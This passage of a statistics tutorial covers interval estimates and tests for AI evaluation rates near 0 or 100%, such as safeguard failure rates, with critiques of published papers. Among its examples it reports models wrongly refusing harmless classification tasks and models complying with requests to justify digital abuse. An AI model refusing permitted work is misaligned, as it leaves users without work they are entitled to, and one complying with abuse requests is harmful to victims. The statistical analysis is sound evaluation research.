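The usual formula gives each rate r a variance of r(1 − r)/n, which is zero when r is 100%. It therefore implies that 20 attacks are enough to know the new safeguard's rate exactly. But a safeguard that stops 95% of attacks in the long run will stop all 20 about 36% of the time, and the usual interval will then run from 100% to 100% and miss the true rate. In rare samples, the interval instead lies entirely below the true rate. Together, these misses reduce the interval's coverage to 64%, instead of the intended 95%.

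By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed, but the theorem doesn't specify how many results are enough. When the true rate is near 0 or 100%, the observed rate in a small sample has a lopsided distribution and is likely to take only a few values. The estimated standard error also depends on the observed rate, so if the observed rate is closer to 0 or 100% than the true rate, the interval is too short as well as off-center.

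A difference between two rates has the same problem. With 20 responses per condition and true rates of 99% and 90%, the usual interval contains the true difference of 9 points about 87% of the time. But if the two true rates are equal and high, both conditions often get a perfect score, and the interval has zero width at zero, which is the true difference. Low coverage can therefore mean that evaluators get the size of real effects wrong, even when false positives are rare.

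### Wilson and Newcombe intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate. It contains every p for which

|r − p| ≤ z √[ p(1 − p)/n ]

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

centre = ( r + z²/2n ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

half-width = [ z / (1 + z²/n) ] × √[ r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ]

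The 95% Wilson interval is centred on the success rate calculated after adding about four imaginary responses, half of them successes. For 20 successes in 20 responses, the interval runs from 83.9% to 100%, and for 18 in 20 it runs from 69.9% to 97.2%. It never has zero width or extends outside 0 to 100%.

With 20 responses and a true rate of 95%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject, does so 98% of the time. Its coverage is at least 95% at every sample size, but it is usually wider than necessary. In simulations reported in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the usual interval's coverage was consistently below 95%, Clopper–Pearson's was almost always above 95%, and Wilson's was mostly within 2.5 points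 of 95%. Wilson's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 responses and a true rate of 95%.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for the success rates of AI agents that operate computers, and describes its coverage as near-nominal with as few as three runs. This description is too optimistic for extreme rates. If an agent's true success rate is 95%, the 95% Wilson interval from three runs contains that rate only when all three succeed, which happens 86% of the time.

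Newcombe's interval for a difference combines the Wilson limits of the two rates. Let l1 and u1 be the limits for the treatment and l0 and u0 those for the control:

lower limit = r1 − r0 − √[ (r1 − l1)² + (u0 − r0)² ]

upper limit = r1 − r0 + √[ (u1 − r1)² + (r0 − l0)² ]

The difference is smallest when the treatment rate is low and the control rate is high, so the lower limit uses l1 and u0. For the two safeguards, the lower limit is 10 − √(16.1² + 7.2²) = −7.7 points, and the upper limit is 10 + √(0² + 20.1²) = 30.1 points.

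Both intervals for the safeguards include zero, but the conclusion can depend on the method. If the old safeguard had stopped 16 of 20 attacks, the usual interval would run from 2.5 to 37.5 points and exclude zero, while Newcombe's would run from −0.1 to 41.6 points and barely include it.

*The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026) proposes an alternative to Newcombe's interval but finds that Newcombe's has the coverage closest to 95% for 68% to 90% of the pairs of true rates it examined, depending on the design. Newcombe's interval is less accurate when the true rates are extreme. For example, with true rates of 99% and 90% and 20 responses each, it covers the difference more than 99% of the time, so it is wider than necessary.

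### The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often such intervals fail in simulated evaluations. The researchers drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This gave 80,000 data sets, and they repeated the simulation five times. They also simulated clustered questions, two language models answering separate questions, and two models answering the same questions with correlated results.

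For a single rate, the usual 95% interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Coverage was worse in smaller samples, and the bootstrap did no better. If a sample has 20 successes and no failures, the usual interval has zero width, and so does the bootstrap interval, because there are no failures to resample. Coverage of the usual interval for a difference in rates was also far below its target in small samples. When questions were clustered and few, neither ordinary nor cluster-robust standard errors gave correct coverage.

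For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing the analyst's beliefs about the rate before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. With a uniform prior, s successes and f failures give a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) posterior. To compare two rates, the analyst draws many values from each posterior, subtracts them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the credible interval.

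For the two safeguards, this gives an interval from about −7 to 27 points and an 88% probability that the new one is better. The same draws give an interval for the odds ratio. When two models answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model that also estimates the correlation between the two sets of results.

They acknowledge that Newcombe's interval is a better frequentist method for differences, but don't use it because it is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. This objection is weak, since computing the interval requires only four Wilson limits and two square roots. The logit's standard error also gives a large-sample interval for the log odds ratio whenever each condition has both successes and failures, contrary to their statement that the central limit theorem can't provide an interval for an odds ratio.

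More importantly, the main simulations favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true rates from the uniform distribution that it uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, as well as several fixed rates. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the usual interval.

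An interval can have correct coverage on average but low coverage at particular rates. With 10 questions and a true rate of 98%, the credible interval from a uniform prior contains the true rate only if all 10 answers are correct, which happens 82% of the time. An evaluator who works mostly with extreme rates would do better with the Wilson interval, whose coverage is 98% in this case.

### Exact and permutation tests

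Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value by counting possible outcomes, without a normal approximation. In the safeguard example, 2 of the 40 attacks succeeded, both against the old safeguard. If the safeguards are equally good, every pair of attacks is equally likely to be the two that succeeded. There are 780 possible pairs, and in 190 of them both attacks are against the old safeguard. The one-sided p-value is therefore 190/780, or 0.24, and the two-sided p-value is 0.49.

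With only two successful attacks, the test could not have given a smaller p-value. If the new safeguard stopped every attack, the old one would have to fail at least five times out of 20 for the two-sided p-value to fall below 0.05.

Fisher's test guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5% at any sample size. The actual rate can be much lower because only a few p-values are possible. For example, if two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and each is tested on 20 attacks, the test wrongly finds a difference about 1.2% of the time. The test is also less likely to detect real differences as a result.

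An analyst can turn the test into an interval by including every odds ratio the test doesn't reject. For the safeguards, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.19 to infinity, even though the logit coefficient has no finite estimate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, such intervals were infinitely wide in 43.5% of data sets with three questions per model and in 1.9% of those with 100.

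A permutation test applies the same reasoning to any measure of difference. The analyst reassigns the condition labels many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. This amounts to Fisher's test for unpaired binary outcomes, and to the exact form of McNemar's test when there is one pair of responses per prompt.

The guarantee applies only to the hypothesis that the condition makes no difference to any response, not to the weaker hypothesis that positive and negative effects average to zero. The permutations must also follow the design, so an evaluator who assigned whole templates to conditions has to reassign whole templates.

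### Calibration results from evalstats

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses an interval or test to suit the sample size and type of data. Its recommendations come from simulations in which the true pass rate was one of 12 values from 2% to 98%. Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results, treating the accuracy on the full benchmark as the truth. Coverage for a single pass rate was:

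| Questions | Usual interval, simulated | Usual interval, real | Wilson, simulated | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 90.7% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

The usual interval has worse coverage in the simulations than on real benchmarks because more than half of the simulated rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. On real benchmarks, its coverage is close to 95% with 100 questions, so a few hundred questions is a cautious threshold for an ordinary pass rate. The percentile bootstrap's coverage was only 69.4% in simulations with 15 questions, and Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 questions.

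For two conditions on the same questions, evalstats uses the Bonett–Price interval. Let n1 be the number of questions passed only under the treatment and n0 the number passed only under the control. The method adds one to each count and two to the total, so that q1 = (n1 + 1)/(n + 2) and q0 = (n0 + 1)/(n + 2). The interval is

q1 − q0 ± 1.96 √{ [ q1 + q0 − (q1 − q0)² ] / (n + 2) }

If the two safeguards had faced the same 20 attacks, n1 would be 2 and n0 would be 0, and the interval would run from −8 to 27 points. The usual paired interval would be no narrower than the unpaired one, because the new safeguard's outcomes don't vary and so can't correlate with the old one's.

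Arawjo adopts a frequentist approach partly so that researchers can keep the methods and p-values that many venues expect. The Bayesian Jeffreys interval did about as well as Wilson's for a single rate, but Arawjo recommends Wilson's for consistency. However, evalstats uses a Bayesian interval to compare ratings on a five-point scale.

For paired binary outcomes, Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price to Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method because it is faster and has better worst-case coverage (91.7% compared with 89.0%). The difference in coverage is only weak evidence that Bonett–Price is better calibrated. Each figure is the lowest of many estimates, and each estimate has a standard error of nearly 2 points because it comes from 300 simulated data sets. Average coverage was about 98% for Bonett–Price and 97% for the Bayesian method, so both are conservative on average. The Bayesian method detected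 real differences slightly more often (24.4% of the time compared with 20.4%).

For p-values in this design, Arawjo recommends a "mid-p" version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The exact test had a false-positive rate of 1.0% and detected 28.4% of the simulated differences. The mid-p version had a false-positive rate of 1.9% and detected 33.2%, but unlike the exact test, it doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate at or below the chosen significance level.

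Better intervals can't make up for too little data. In one demonstration, Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support tickets on repeated samples of 20 tickets from a set of 120. The highest-scoring prompt was suboptimal in 43% of the samples. After correcting for the 28 comparisons between prompts, evalstats could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of the samples, compared with 97% when each sample had 80 tickets.

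### Partial pooling and priors

An evaluator with many small evaluations can also combine them. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes multilevel Bayesian models for this, including for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. With binary outcomes, the basic model is a logit whose coefficients have prior distributions and vary between evaluations, subject areas or language models.

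Such models use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the common average. Suppose a safeguard stops about 80% of attacks in most categories but 10 of 10 in a new one. If the other categories carry as much weight as 10 attacks, the new category's estimate is (10 + 8)/20, or 90%. If the safeguard had stopped 100 of 100, the estimate would be 108/110, or 98%. A multilevel logit pools log-odds, so its arithmetic is different, and it gives the other categories less weight if the data show that categories differ a lot.

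Pooling reduces the average error when the categories are broadly similar. It can mislead when the new category differs from the others in a way the evaluator hasn't included as a predictor, for example because the safeguard was built for that category. With only a few categories, the prior largely determines the amount of pooling.

Even a uniform prior can have a large effect. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) gives each question's success probability its own uniform prior, without pooling. The resulting formulas for the average success rate and its uncertainty are simple and don't rely on the central limit theorem, and the estimates rank language models in the same order as raw accuracy. But with one response per question, a correct answer gives a posterior mean of 2/3. A language model that answers 20 of 20 questions correctly therefore gets an estimated success rate of 67%,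 with a standard deviation of about 5 points. This happens because the separate priors together imply, before any data, that the average over 20 questions is probably near 50%. The effect shrinks with more responses per question, and Hariri and colleagues used up to 80.

Luettgau and colleagues compare their multilevel Bayesian models with conventional methods, mainly t-tests, in a table. They give 20 to 30 data points per group as the rule of thumb for a t-test, and note that an analyst must average repeated responses first, which discards information about their variation. They acknowledge that their own models require the analyst to choose priors and check that the fitting procedure has converged.

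Some of the contrasts in the table are too strong. Contrary to the table, conventional methods do quantify the uncertainty of parameter estimates, through standard errors and confidence intervals. A random-intercept logit fitted by maximum likelihood also handles repeated samples and groups of unequal size. The Bayesian version is most useful when there is too little data to estimate the differences between groups and the evaluator has defensible prior information about them.

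Luettgau and colleagues also write that a single multilevel model needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Pooling does pull a group's estimate toward the average when the group scored unusually high by chance. But it doesn't guarantee that the chance of any false positive across a set of comparisons is at most 5%, which the corrections in evalstats are meant to ensure.

Both Bayesian papers suggest declaring a difference when two credible intervals don't overlap. This rule is stricter than it looks, because 95% intervals for two independent estimates with equal standard errors stop overlapping only when the two-sided p-value falls below about 0.006. Checking whether an interval for the difference itself excludes zero is more direct.

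### A laboratory trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method can matter. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

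Four of 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, which had no language models. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's test for an improvement, which gives a p-value of 0.759. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. With five successes in the internet group, the language model group would have needed 13 successes (17%) for a p-value below 0.05. The trial therefore could not reliably detect a doubling of the success rate.

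Because so few participants succeeded, Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical Bayesian logit to data from all five tasks. This model partially pools the effects across tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. For completing the core tasks, the estimated risk ratio is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that language models help is 85.5%. The primary analysis has the same upper limit of 2.62 by coincidence.

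The primary analysis uses one yes-or-no result per participant, with only nine successes in total, while the hierarchical model uses up to five results per participant. Success rates were higher with language models in four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. Pooling this evidence moves the estimate for the core tasks from below 1 to above 1.

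The primary analysis also needs fewer assumptions than the hierarchical model. Fisher's test relies on the random assignment, and Hong and colleagues registered the outcome in advance. The hierarchical model assumes that the effects on different tasks are similar on the log-odds scale. The choice of scale matters because success rates differ so much between tasks. In the cell culture task, an odds ratio of 1.8 corresponds to a risk ratio of only 1.25, but in a task with a success rate of 6.6% it would correspond to a risk ratio of 1.7. A model that pooled risk ratios or percentage-point differences could therefore predict a different benefit for the harder tasks.

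Hong and colleagues developed the hierarchical analysis after seeing the results and chose the model by cross-validation, which compares how well models predict data left out of the fit. Other versions gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks. With only five tasks, the prediction for a new task depends heavily on the assumption that it resembles those five. The estimate of 1.42 is a reasonable summary of modest gains across these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about whether language models help novices complete the whole sequence.

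## Rates near zero or one

Both models can be unreliable even in a large sample when one of the two outcomes is very rare. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 attacks to a language model under its old system prompt and 200 other attacks under a new one. The safeguard never fails under the old prompt and fails six times under the new one. The linear model estimates a rise of 3.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points and a p-value of 0.013. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. The logit coefficient has no finite estimate.

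The number of failures limits the analysis much more than the number of attacks does. With 10,000 attacks per condition but the same zero and six failures, the two p-values would be 0.014 and 0.03, and the logit coefficient would still be infinite.

### Separation

The logit fails here because of separation, meaning that the predictors perfectly predict the outcome for at least some responses. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Logistic Regression Models*, called separation complete when the predictors divide all the ones from all the zeros, and quasi-complete when they do so for only part of the data. The example is quasi-complete because the old prompt produced only zeros, while the new prompt produced both outcomes.

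Maximum likelihood matches the fitted failure rate under the new prompt to the observed 3%, which fixes a + b at log(6/194), or −3.48. It would also have to match 0% under the old prompt, but no finite coefficient gives a fitted probability of exactly 0 or 1, as *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) notes. A larger b means a lower a, and so a fitted rate closer to 0%:

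| b | Odds ratio | Fitted rate, old prompt | Log-likelihood | Standard error of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.42% | −27.7838 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.02% | −26.9901 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.0001% | −26.9487 | 60 |
| 20 | 485 million | practically 0% | −26.9484 | 8,900 |

The log-likelihood keeps rising as b increases, but by less and less. Software stops when the improvement falls below a set tolerance, so the reported coefficient depends on that tolerance. The standard error grows faster than the coefficient because the likelihood becomes almost flat. The usual Wald test divides the coefficient by its standard error, which gives a p-value close to 1 even though all six failures occurred under the same prompt.

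A likelihood-ratio test compares the best fit with and without the treatment, so it still works when b is infinite. But it gives a p-value of 0.004 here, far below the 0.03 from Fisher's test, because its large-sample approximation is poor with so few failures.

Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, use data from a survey about trips to a lake in Texas, in which everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had also visited. R's logistic regression stopped after 15 iterations with a coefficient of 15.98 on the fee, a standard error of 602.9 and a p-value of 0.98. The confidence interval had a lower limit of −25.6 and no upper limit. Rusch and colleagues warn that an analyst might conclude that the fee doesn't matter and drop it from the model. Their R package, divoRce, checks for separation directly and identifies the variables and observations responsible.

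Separation occurs easily in AI evaluations because many regressions give each language model its own intercept. If a language model never fails, its intercept goes to minus infinity, which is why Bonás and colleagues left three language models out of their *Lumen-bench* regression.

### Firth's penalty

Firth (1993), in *Bias Reduction of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, proposed maximising a penalised log-likelihood:

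ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

Here ℓ is the ordinary log-likelihood, β is the list of coefficients, and |I(β)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. With two conditions and no covariates, the determinant is

n0·p0(1 − p0) × n1·p1(1 − p1)

As p0 approaches zero, the determinant also approaches zero, and its logarithm falls without limit. This fall outweighs the tiny gains in likelihood from a larger b, so the penalised estimate is finite.

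Half the logarithm of p(1 − p) is ½ log p + ½ log(1 − p), which is exactly what half a failure and half a success would add to the log-likelihood. The penalty therefore adds half a count to each cell of the table:

odds ratio = (6.5/194.5) / (0.5/200.5) = 13.4

With covariates the adjustment varies between responses, and software has to find the estimate by iteration.

A Wald interval around the estimate of 13.4 runs from about 0.7 to 240, with a p-value of 0.08. A profile interval, which includes every odds ratio that a penalised likelihood-ratio test would not reject, runs from about 1.6 to 1,750, with a p-value of 0.013. Heinze and Schemper (2002) recommended the profile method in *A Solution to the Problem of Separation in Logistic Regression* because the likelihood is so lopsided. The six failures rule out a small reduction in the odds but hardly limit the size of a possible increase.

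The penalty has uses beyond the ordinary logit. *Adressing Separation* (2026) adds it to a joint model for repeated measurements and the time until trainees drop out of vocational training. *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE for Correlated Binary Data with an Odds-Ratio Parameterization* (2026) applies a similar penalty to clustered binary responses. In simulations where one covariate completely determined the outcome, the method's tests detected that covariate every time.

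Clustering can greatly weaken the evidence when failures are rare. If the six failures came from repeated samples of only two attacks, and the system prompt made no difference, both attacks would fall under the same prompt about half the time. The p-value would then be about 0.5. Firth's penalty would not correct for this because it treats the 400 responses as independent.

### Priors and exact methods

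A prior on the coefficient also keeps the estimate finite. *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models* (Gelman et al., 2008) suggests a Cauchy distribution centred at zero with a scale of 2.5. This distribution is bell-shaped with heavy tails, so it makes enormous log odds ratios unlikely without ruling out large ones. In the example, the most probable odds ratio under this prior is 13.2, close to Firth's estimate.

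A tighter normal prior, with a standard deviation of 1, puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/7 and 7 and sharply reduces the estimate, to 3.7. The data alone give no upper limit, so the estimate depends heavily on how plausible the evaluator considers very large effects.

Exact logistic regression extends Fisher's exact test to regressions with covariates. It needs neither priors nor large-sample approximations. In the example, its 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.2 to infinity. Software can also report the odds ratio at which there would be a 50% chance that all six failures occur under the new prompt. Here that odds ratio is 8.4. The method becomes impractical with many covariates, and with a continuous covariate there may be almost no other arrangements of the outcomes to compare with the observed one.

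### The average effect under each remedy

These remedies were designed to give finite coefficients. The average effect in percentage points is finite even without them, because the ordinary logit's fitted rates approach 0% and 3% as its coefficient grows.

| Method | Odds ratio | Old prompt | New prompt | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | Infinite | 0% | 3.00% | 3.00 |
| Firth's penalty | 13.4 | 0.25% | 3.23% | 2.99 |
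| Firth's penalty, corrected intercept | 13.4 | 0.21% | 2.79% | 2.57 |
| Cauchy prior | 13.2 | 0.22% | 2.82% | 2.60 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 3.7 | 0.65% | 2.35% | 1.70 |

Firth's penalty raises both fitted rates by about a quarter of a percentage point, which hardly changes the difference but raises the average fitted rate from 1.50% to 1.74%. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* therefore combines the penalty with the FLIC correction, which re-estimates the intercept so that the average fitted rate matches the observed one. In this example, the correction restores the average to 1.50% but makes the estimated effect smaller, because it keeps the penalised odds ratio of 13.4 instead of the infinite one.

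An evaluator who wants an unbiased estimate of the average effect can use the raw difference. Shrinking it with a prior may reduce the typical error if large effects are rare, but the evaluator should report that the prior changed the estimate.

*Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* simulates trials with at most 150 participants. Several versions of standardisation gave too many false positives in the smallest trials. Robust or penalised versions gave fewer but were less likely to detect real effects.

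The same paper includes an exact unconditional test, which calculates a p-value for every possible shared failure rate and reports the largest. Unlike Fisher's test, it does not treat the total number of failures as fixed. When failure rates are near zero or one, the result depends on how the test ranks possible outcomes. Ranking them by the raw difference, as the paper's formula does, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.29 for zero and six failures. This is because a difference of six failures is not unusual at a shared failure rate of 50%, which the test includes even though the data clearly rule it out. Dividing each difference by its standard error before ranking avoids the problem.

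### Rare-events logit

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied outcomes such as wars, where zeros can outnumber ones by hundreds or thousands. They showed that maximum likelihood gives biased log-odds in such data even when every estimate is finite. For a single rate p and n responses, the bias is approximately

(p − 0.5) / [ n·p(1 − p) ]

For a rare outcome, the bias in the estimated log-odds is roughly −1 divided by twice the expected number of events. A safeguard with a 1% failure rate has ten expected failures in 1,000 attacks, so its estimated log-odds are too low by about 0.05 on average.

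The bias in a treatment coefficient is the difference between the biases in the two conditions. With true failure rates of 1% and 3% and 1,000 attacks in each condition, the coefficient is biased upward by about 0.03, while its standard error is 0.37. King and Zeng's correction subtracts an estimate of the bias from the maximum-likelihood coefficients. It makes little difference in this case, and it can't be used under separation because there is no finite coefficient to correct.

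They also found that the logit can underestimate the probability of a rare event for particular covariate values, and proposed an adjustment for uncertainty in the coefficients. This underestimation does not affect the average effect in a balanced evaluation, because the logit's fitted probabilities average to the observed rate in each condition, and those rates are unbiased. The estimated log-odds are biased only because the conversion from a rate to log-odds is nonlinear.

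King and Zeng's advice on collecting data may be more useful to evaluators. If an outcome is rare, an analyst can keep every event and only a random sample of the non-events. Suppose a developer has found all the safeguard failures in its logs, which make up 0.1% of conversations, and wants human reviewers to record covariates for them and for an equal number of other conversations. In the reviewed sample, half of the conversations are failures. The logit's slopes still estimate the right quantities if the model is correct, and only the intercept is wrong. To correct it, the analyst subtracts

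log{ [ (1 − t)/t ] × [ s/(1 − s) ] }

where t is the share of failures in all the logs and s their share in the sample. Here the correction is log(999), or 6.9. The linear coefficients are also distorted by this sampling, but a change of intercept can't repair them. The analyst has to weight the sampled non-failures back up to their true number, and has to use the same weights when averaging the logit's predictions.

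### Groups with no variation

The old system prompt had no failures, so it adds nothing to the linear model's standard error, and the 95% interval of 0.6 to 5.4 points includes only the uncertainty about the new prompt. Newcombe's interval, which accounts for the possibility that the old prompt's failure rate is as high as 1.9%, runs from 0.5 to 6.4 points.

The gap is wider for p-values. With zero and four failures, the linear model gives a p-value of 0.044 and Fisher's test gives 0.12. If the system prompt has no effect and exactly four of the 400 attacks succeed, all four will fall in the same condition 12% of the time, and the linear test will be significant each time. Its false-positive rate is only about 4% when both true failure rates are 1%, because the failures usually split more evenly, but evaluators should distrust its p-value when one condition has no failures.

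Newcombe's interval also remains usable when neither condition has any failures. For 0 of 200 in both, it runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points.

Bootstrapping doesn't help either. For zero and six failures, a percentile bootstrap gives an interval from about 1.0 to 5.5 points, and its lower limit is even further from zero than the linear model's. Cluster-robust standard errors fail in the same way, because the residuals in every old-prompt cluster sum to zero.

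*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) compares how often four small open-weight models refuse harmful requests in English and Somali. Each model received the same 100 requests once in each language. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B refused all 100 English requests, so the bootstrap intervals for their English refusal rates had zero width at 100%. Dahir replaced them with Wilson intervals of 96% to 100%.

That corrected the intervals for the two rates, but Dahir still bootstrapped the gaps between languages. The English responses of these two models therefore add no uncertainty to the gaps. The paired Bonett–Price interval gives slightly different results:

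| | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Gap, bootstrap interval | Gap, Bonett–Price interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 88 to 98 points | 85 to 97 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 31 to 50 points | 29 to 49 points |

The gaps are so large that the choice of method makes no practical difference. Dahir also reports exact McNemar tests, which give very small p-values. The choice would matter for a smaller gap. If a model refused all 100 requests in English and 96 in Somali, the bootstrap interval would run from about 1 to 8 percentage points, which excludes zero, but the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125.

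A low refusal rate in Somali also doesn't mean that the models gave harmful help. Of Llama's 100 Somali responses, only 12 complied with the request, and 81 were unclear, for example because they were incoherent or in the wrong language.

### An odds ratio of 311

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses the linear model partly because of near-separation. The paper tests whether language models refuse the same political request more often when it concerns China. Each request asked for help with a lawful activity, such as organising a petition or writing an opinion piece. It had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, differing only in the names of places and the government. The requests also varied in whether the activity involved organising other people and whether it supported or opposed the government, which made 216 political requests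 across 18 topics.

Four Chinese-developed models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of those about foreign countries. The main analysis, a linear probability model with fixed effects for topic and language model, gives an effect of 62.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1 clustered by topic. Because the design is balanced, this effect is the difference between the two rates.

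Liu and colleagues fit a logit with the same fixed effects as a robustness check and report an odds ratio of 311, with a 95% interval from 129 to 752. They attribute the estimate's size and imprecision to near-separation, which they give as one reason for using the linear model in the main text.

Near-separation does not convincingly explain the size of the estimate. The models answered 40 of the 288 requests about China and refused 69 of the 288 about foreign countries, so both outcomes are common in both conditions. The reported interval implies a standard error of 0.45 on the log-odds scale, and the estimate is almost 13 times as large, whereas under separation the standard error would be much larger than the estimate.

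The raw rates give a marginal odds ratio of about 20. The much larger odds ratio is conditional on topic, language model, type of activity and political direction, several of which strongly predict refusal. Non-collapsibility can explain the increase, but confounding can't, because the setting is balanced across all four variables.

The odds ratio of 311 also doesn't match the paper's regression table, which lists a coefficient of 5.20 with a standard error of 0.39, equivalent to an odds ratio of 181 with an interval from about 84 to 390. The odds ratios for the other two factors don't match their coefficients either, so the text and the table probably come from different regressions.

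An appendix converts the linear results into predicted refusal rates of about 80% for China and 22% for the other places, a gap of 58 points. In a balanced design, these averages should equal the observed rates, which give a gap of 62 points. The gaps probably differ because the predictions come from an earlier coding of the responses. Resolving disagreements between the two AI reviewers raised the estimated gap from 58.7 to 62.2 points.

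Actual separation does occur in this experiment among the four US-developed models, which refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of the 288 about foreign countries. A logit comparing these conditions has no finite coefficient, while the linear model estimates a difference of 22.9 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7. The linear model is a sound choice for both groups of models because Liu and colleagues defined their main quantity as a difference in refusal rates, which is a better justification than near-separation.

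### A coefficient of −19.34

Separation can also go unnoticed in published results. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 16 open-weight models wrongly refused harmless classification tasks when asked to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black person or a Muslim. Each model received about 127,000 prompts. A logistic regression compared every model with Llama2-13B, which refused about half the time. The coefficient is −19.34 for both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues read it as a strong negative association with refusal.

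For Qwen2.5-32B, this is almost certainly separation, because its refusal rate is listed as 0% on all three tasks. Huge coefficients that aren't statistically significant are typical of separation, and the two coefficients of −19.34 are the only ones for language models without a star for significance. Even Llama2-7B's −0.47 has one.

The evidence for separation is less clear for Qwen2.5-7B. Its listed refusal rate on one task is 0.19%, which would mean about 90 refusals and rule out separation. But Gemma-7B has the same rate on that task and a coefficient of only −8.40, and elsewhere the paper lists Qwen2.5-7B among the models with no false refusals. The two Qwen models also have identical coefficients, which suggests that neither had any refusals in the regression data and that the 0.19% is a mistake.

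The paper calls the regression "regularized", which usually means that a penalty keeps coefficients small. Any such penalty must have been very weak. Llama3.2-3B has a coefficient of −9.32 and refused roughly 47 times, while a coefficient of −19.34 implies about 0.002 expected refusals in 127,000 prompts. Firth's penalty would give about −14 instead of −19.34, and a ridge penalty equivalent to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 would give about −11.

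The conclusion that Qwen2.5-32B refuses far less than Llama2-13B is still correct. Its refusal rate is about 49 percentage points lower, and the difference between Llama3.2-3B and Llama2-13B is almost exactly the same. The coefficients of −19.34 and −9.32 look very different on a chart, but they correspond to refusal rates that differ by about 0.04 percentage points.

### When one response determines the odds ratio

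An odds ratio can be finite and still depend on very few responses. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked language models to write justifications for digital abuse, such as secretly tracking someone. They varied the victim's relationship to the user, with 320 prompts for each type of relationship:

| | Complied, spouse or cohabiting partner | Complied, stranger | Difference | Adjusted odds ratio |
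|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 320 | 1 of 320 | 9.1 points | 36.9 (5.0 to 274.8) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 49 of 320 | 11 of 320 | 11.9 points | 5.2 (2.7 to 10.3) |

The relationship had a larger effect on Claude's behaviour when measured in odds, and on ChatGPT's when measured in percentage points. Neither ranking is well established, because the difference between the log odds ratios has a p-value of about 0.07 and the difference between the percentage-point effects is about one standard error.

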